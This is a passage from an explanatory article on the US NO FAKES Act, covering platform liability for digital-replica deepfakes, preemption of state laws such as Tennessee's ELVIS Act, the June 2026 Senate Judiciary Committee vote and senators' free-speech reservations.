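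Under the bill, a platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, provided it had registered an agent to receive complaints. A convincing political deepfake is plainly a replica, and the difficult question is whether it counts as satire. A platform that reasonably but mistakenly believed it did would not qualify for the same limit on damages. NetChoice's warning about excessive removals is therefore persuasive for realistic satire, but much less so for fraudulent advertisements, which no exception protects.

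### What would happen to state laws

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's main supporters, told the committee that America needs "one set of rules for AI". The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but with large exceptions. It would preserve state laws on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, and state rules on sexual or election-related replicas, whenever they were passed.

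Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices and likenesses, would therefore remain in force, and a person in Tennessee could have both state and federal claims over the same fake song. Keeping such laws helps people who already have strong state protection, but it supports NetChoice's complaint that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. A platform that followed the federal rules on a political deepfake might still have to check the election law of every state where people watched it.

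### The committee vote and the senators' reservations

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Donaldson called the vote unanimous, but a voice vote does not record each senator's position, and several senators had reservations. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, warned that the draft raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech". Roll Call reported that Ted Cruz of Texas and Eric Schmitt of Missouri, both Republicans, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also noted concerns. Padilla thought the new version was much better than earlier ones but wanted its duties better tailored to different services, including music streaming, video games and smaller platforms.

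The committee also adopted an amendment for accidental lookalikes. If a computer-generated character resembled a real person by coincidence, its maker would not be liable if the person was not publicly known or their likeness had no commercial value. This would protect a game studio, for example, if a shopkeeper it invented happened to look like a private citizen.

YouTube and TikTok both support the bill, even though it would expose platforms to damages. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Disney, major record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed an earlier Senate version. The union has since gathered more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter in favour.

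YouTube's endorsement shows that one very large platform thinks it could operate under the rules. It is weaker evidence about smaller platforms, because YouTube already has a complaint system and fingerprinting technology that a new competitor would have to build or buy. The bill would not regulate general AI generators, and it would let YouTube keep its detection tool voluntary.

The committee sent the amended bill to the full Senate on June 24. The House would also have to approve it, but by late June the House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill. Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to include the NO FAKES Act in a larger package on AI and child safety.

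Cruz's reservations matter because senators often try to pass bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. When Cruz sought unanimous consent for his own TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, Senator Cory Booker objected, and the bill did not become law until the following year.

The senators could answer much of the free-speech objection without weakening the right. They could limit a platform's liability to actual damages when it reasonably believed that a video was satire or news, as the bill already does when a platform reasonably believed that a video was not a replica. They could also let uploaders sign a counter-notice electronically and let platforms restore political videos within a day or two during an election campaign. The eighth-grader in Wilmington would keep the same protection, because a humiliating fake of a child is very unlikely to pass for political satire.
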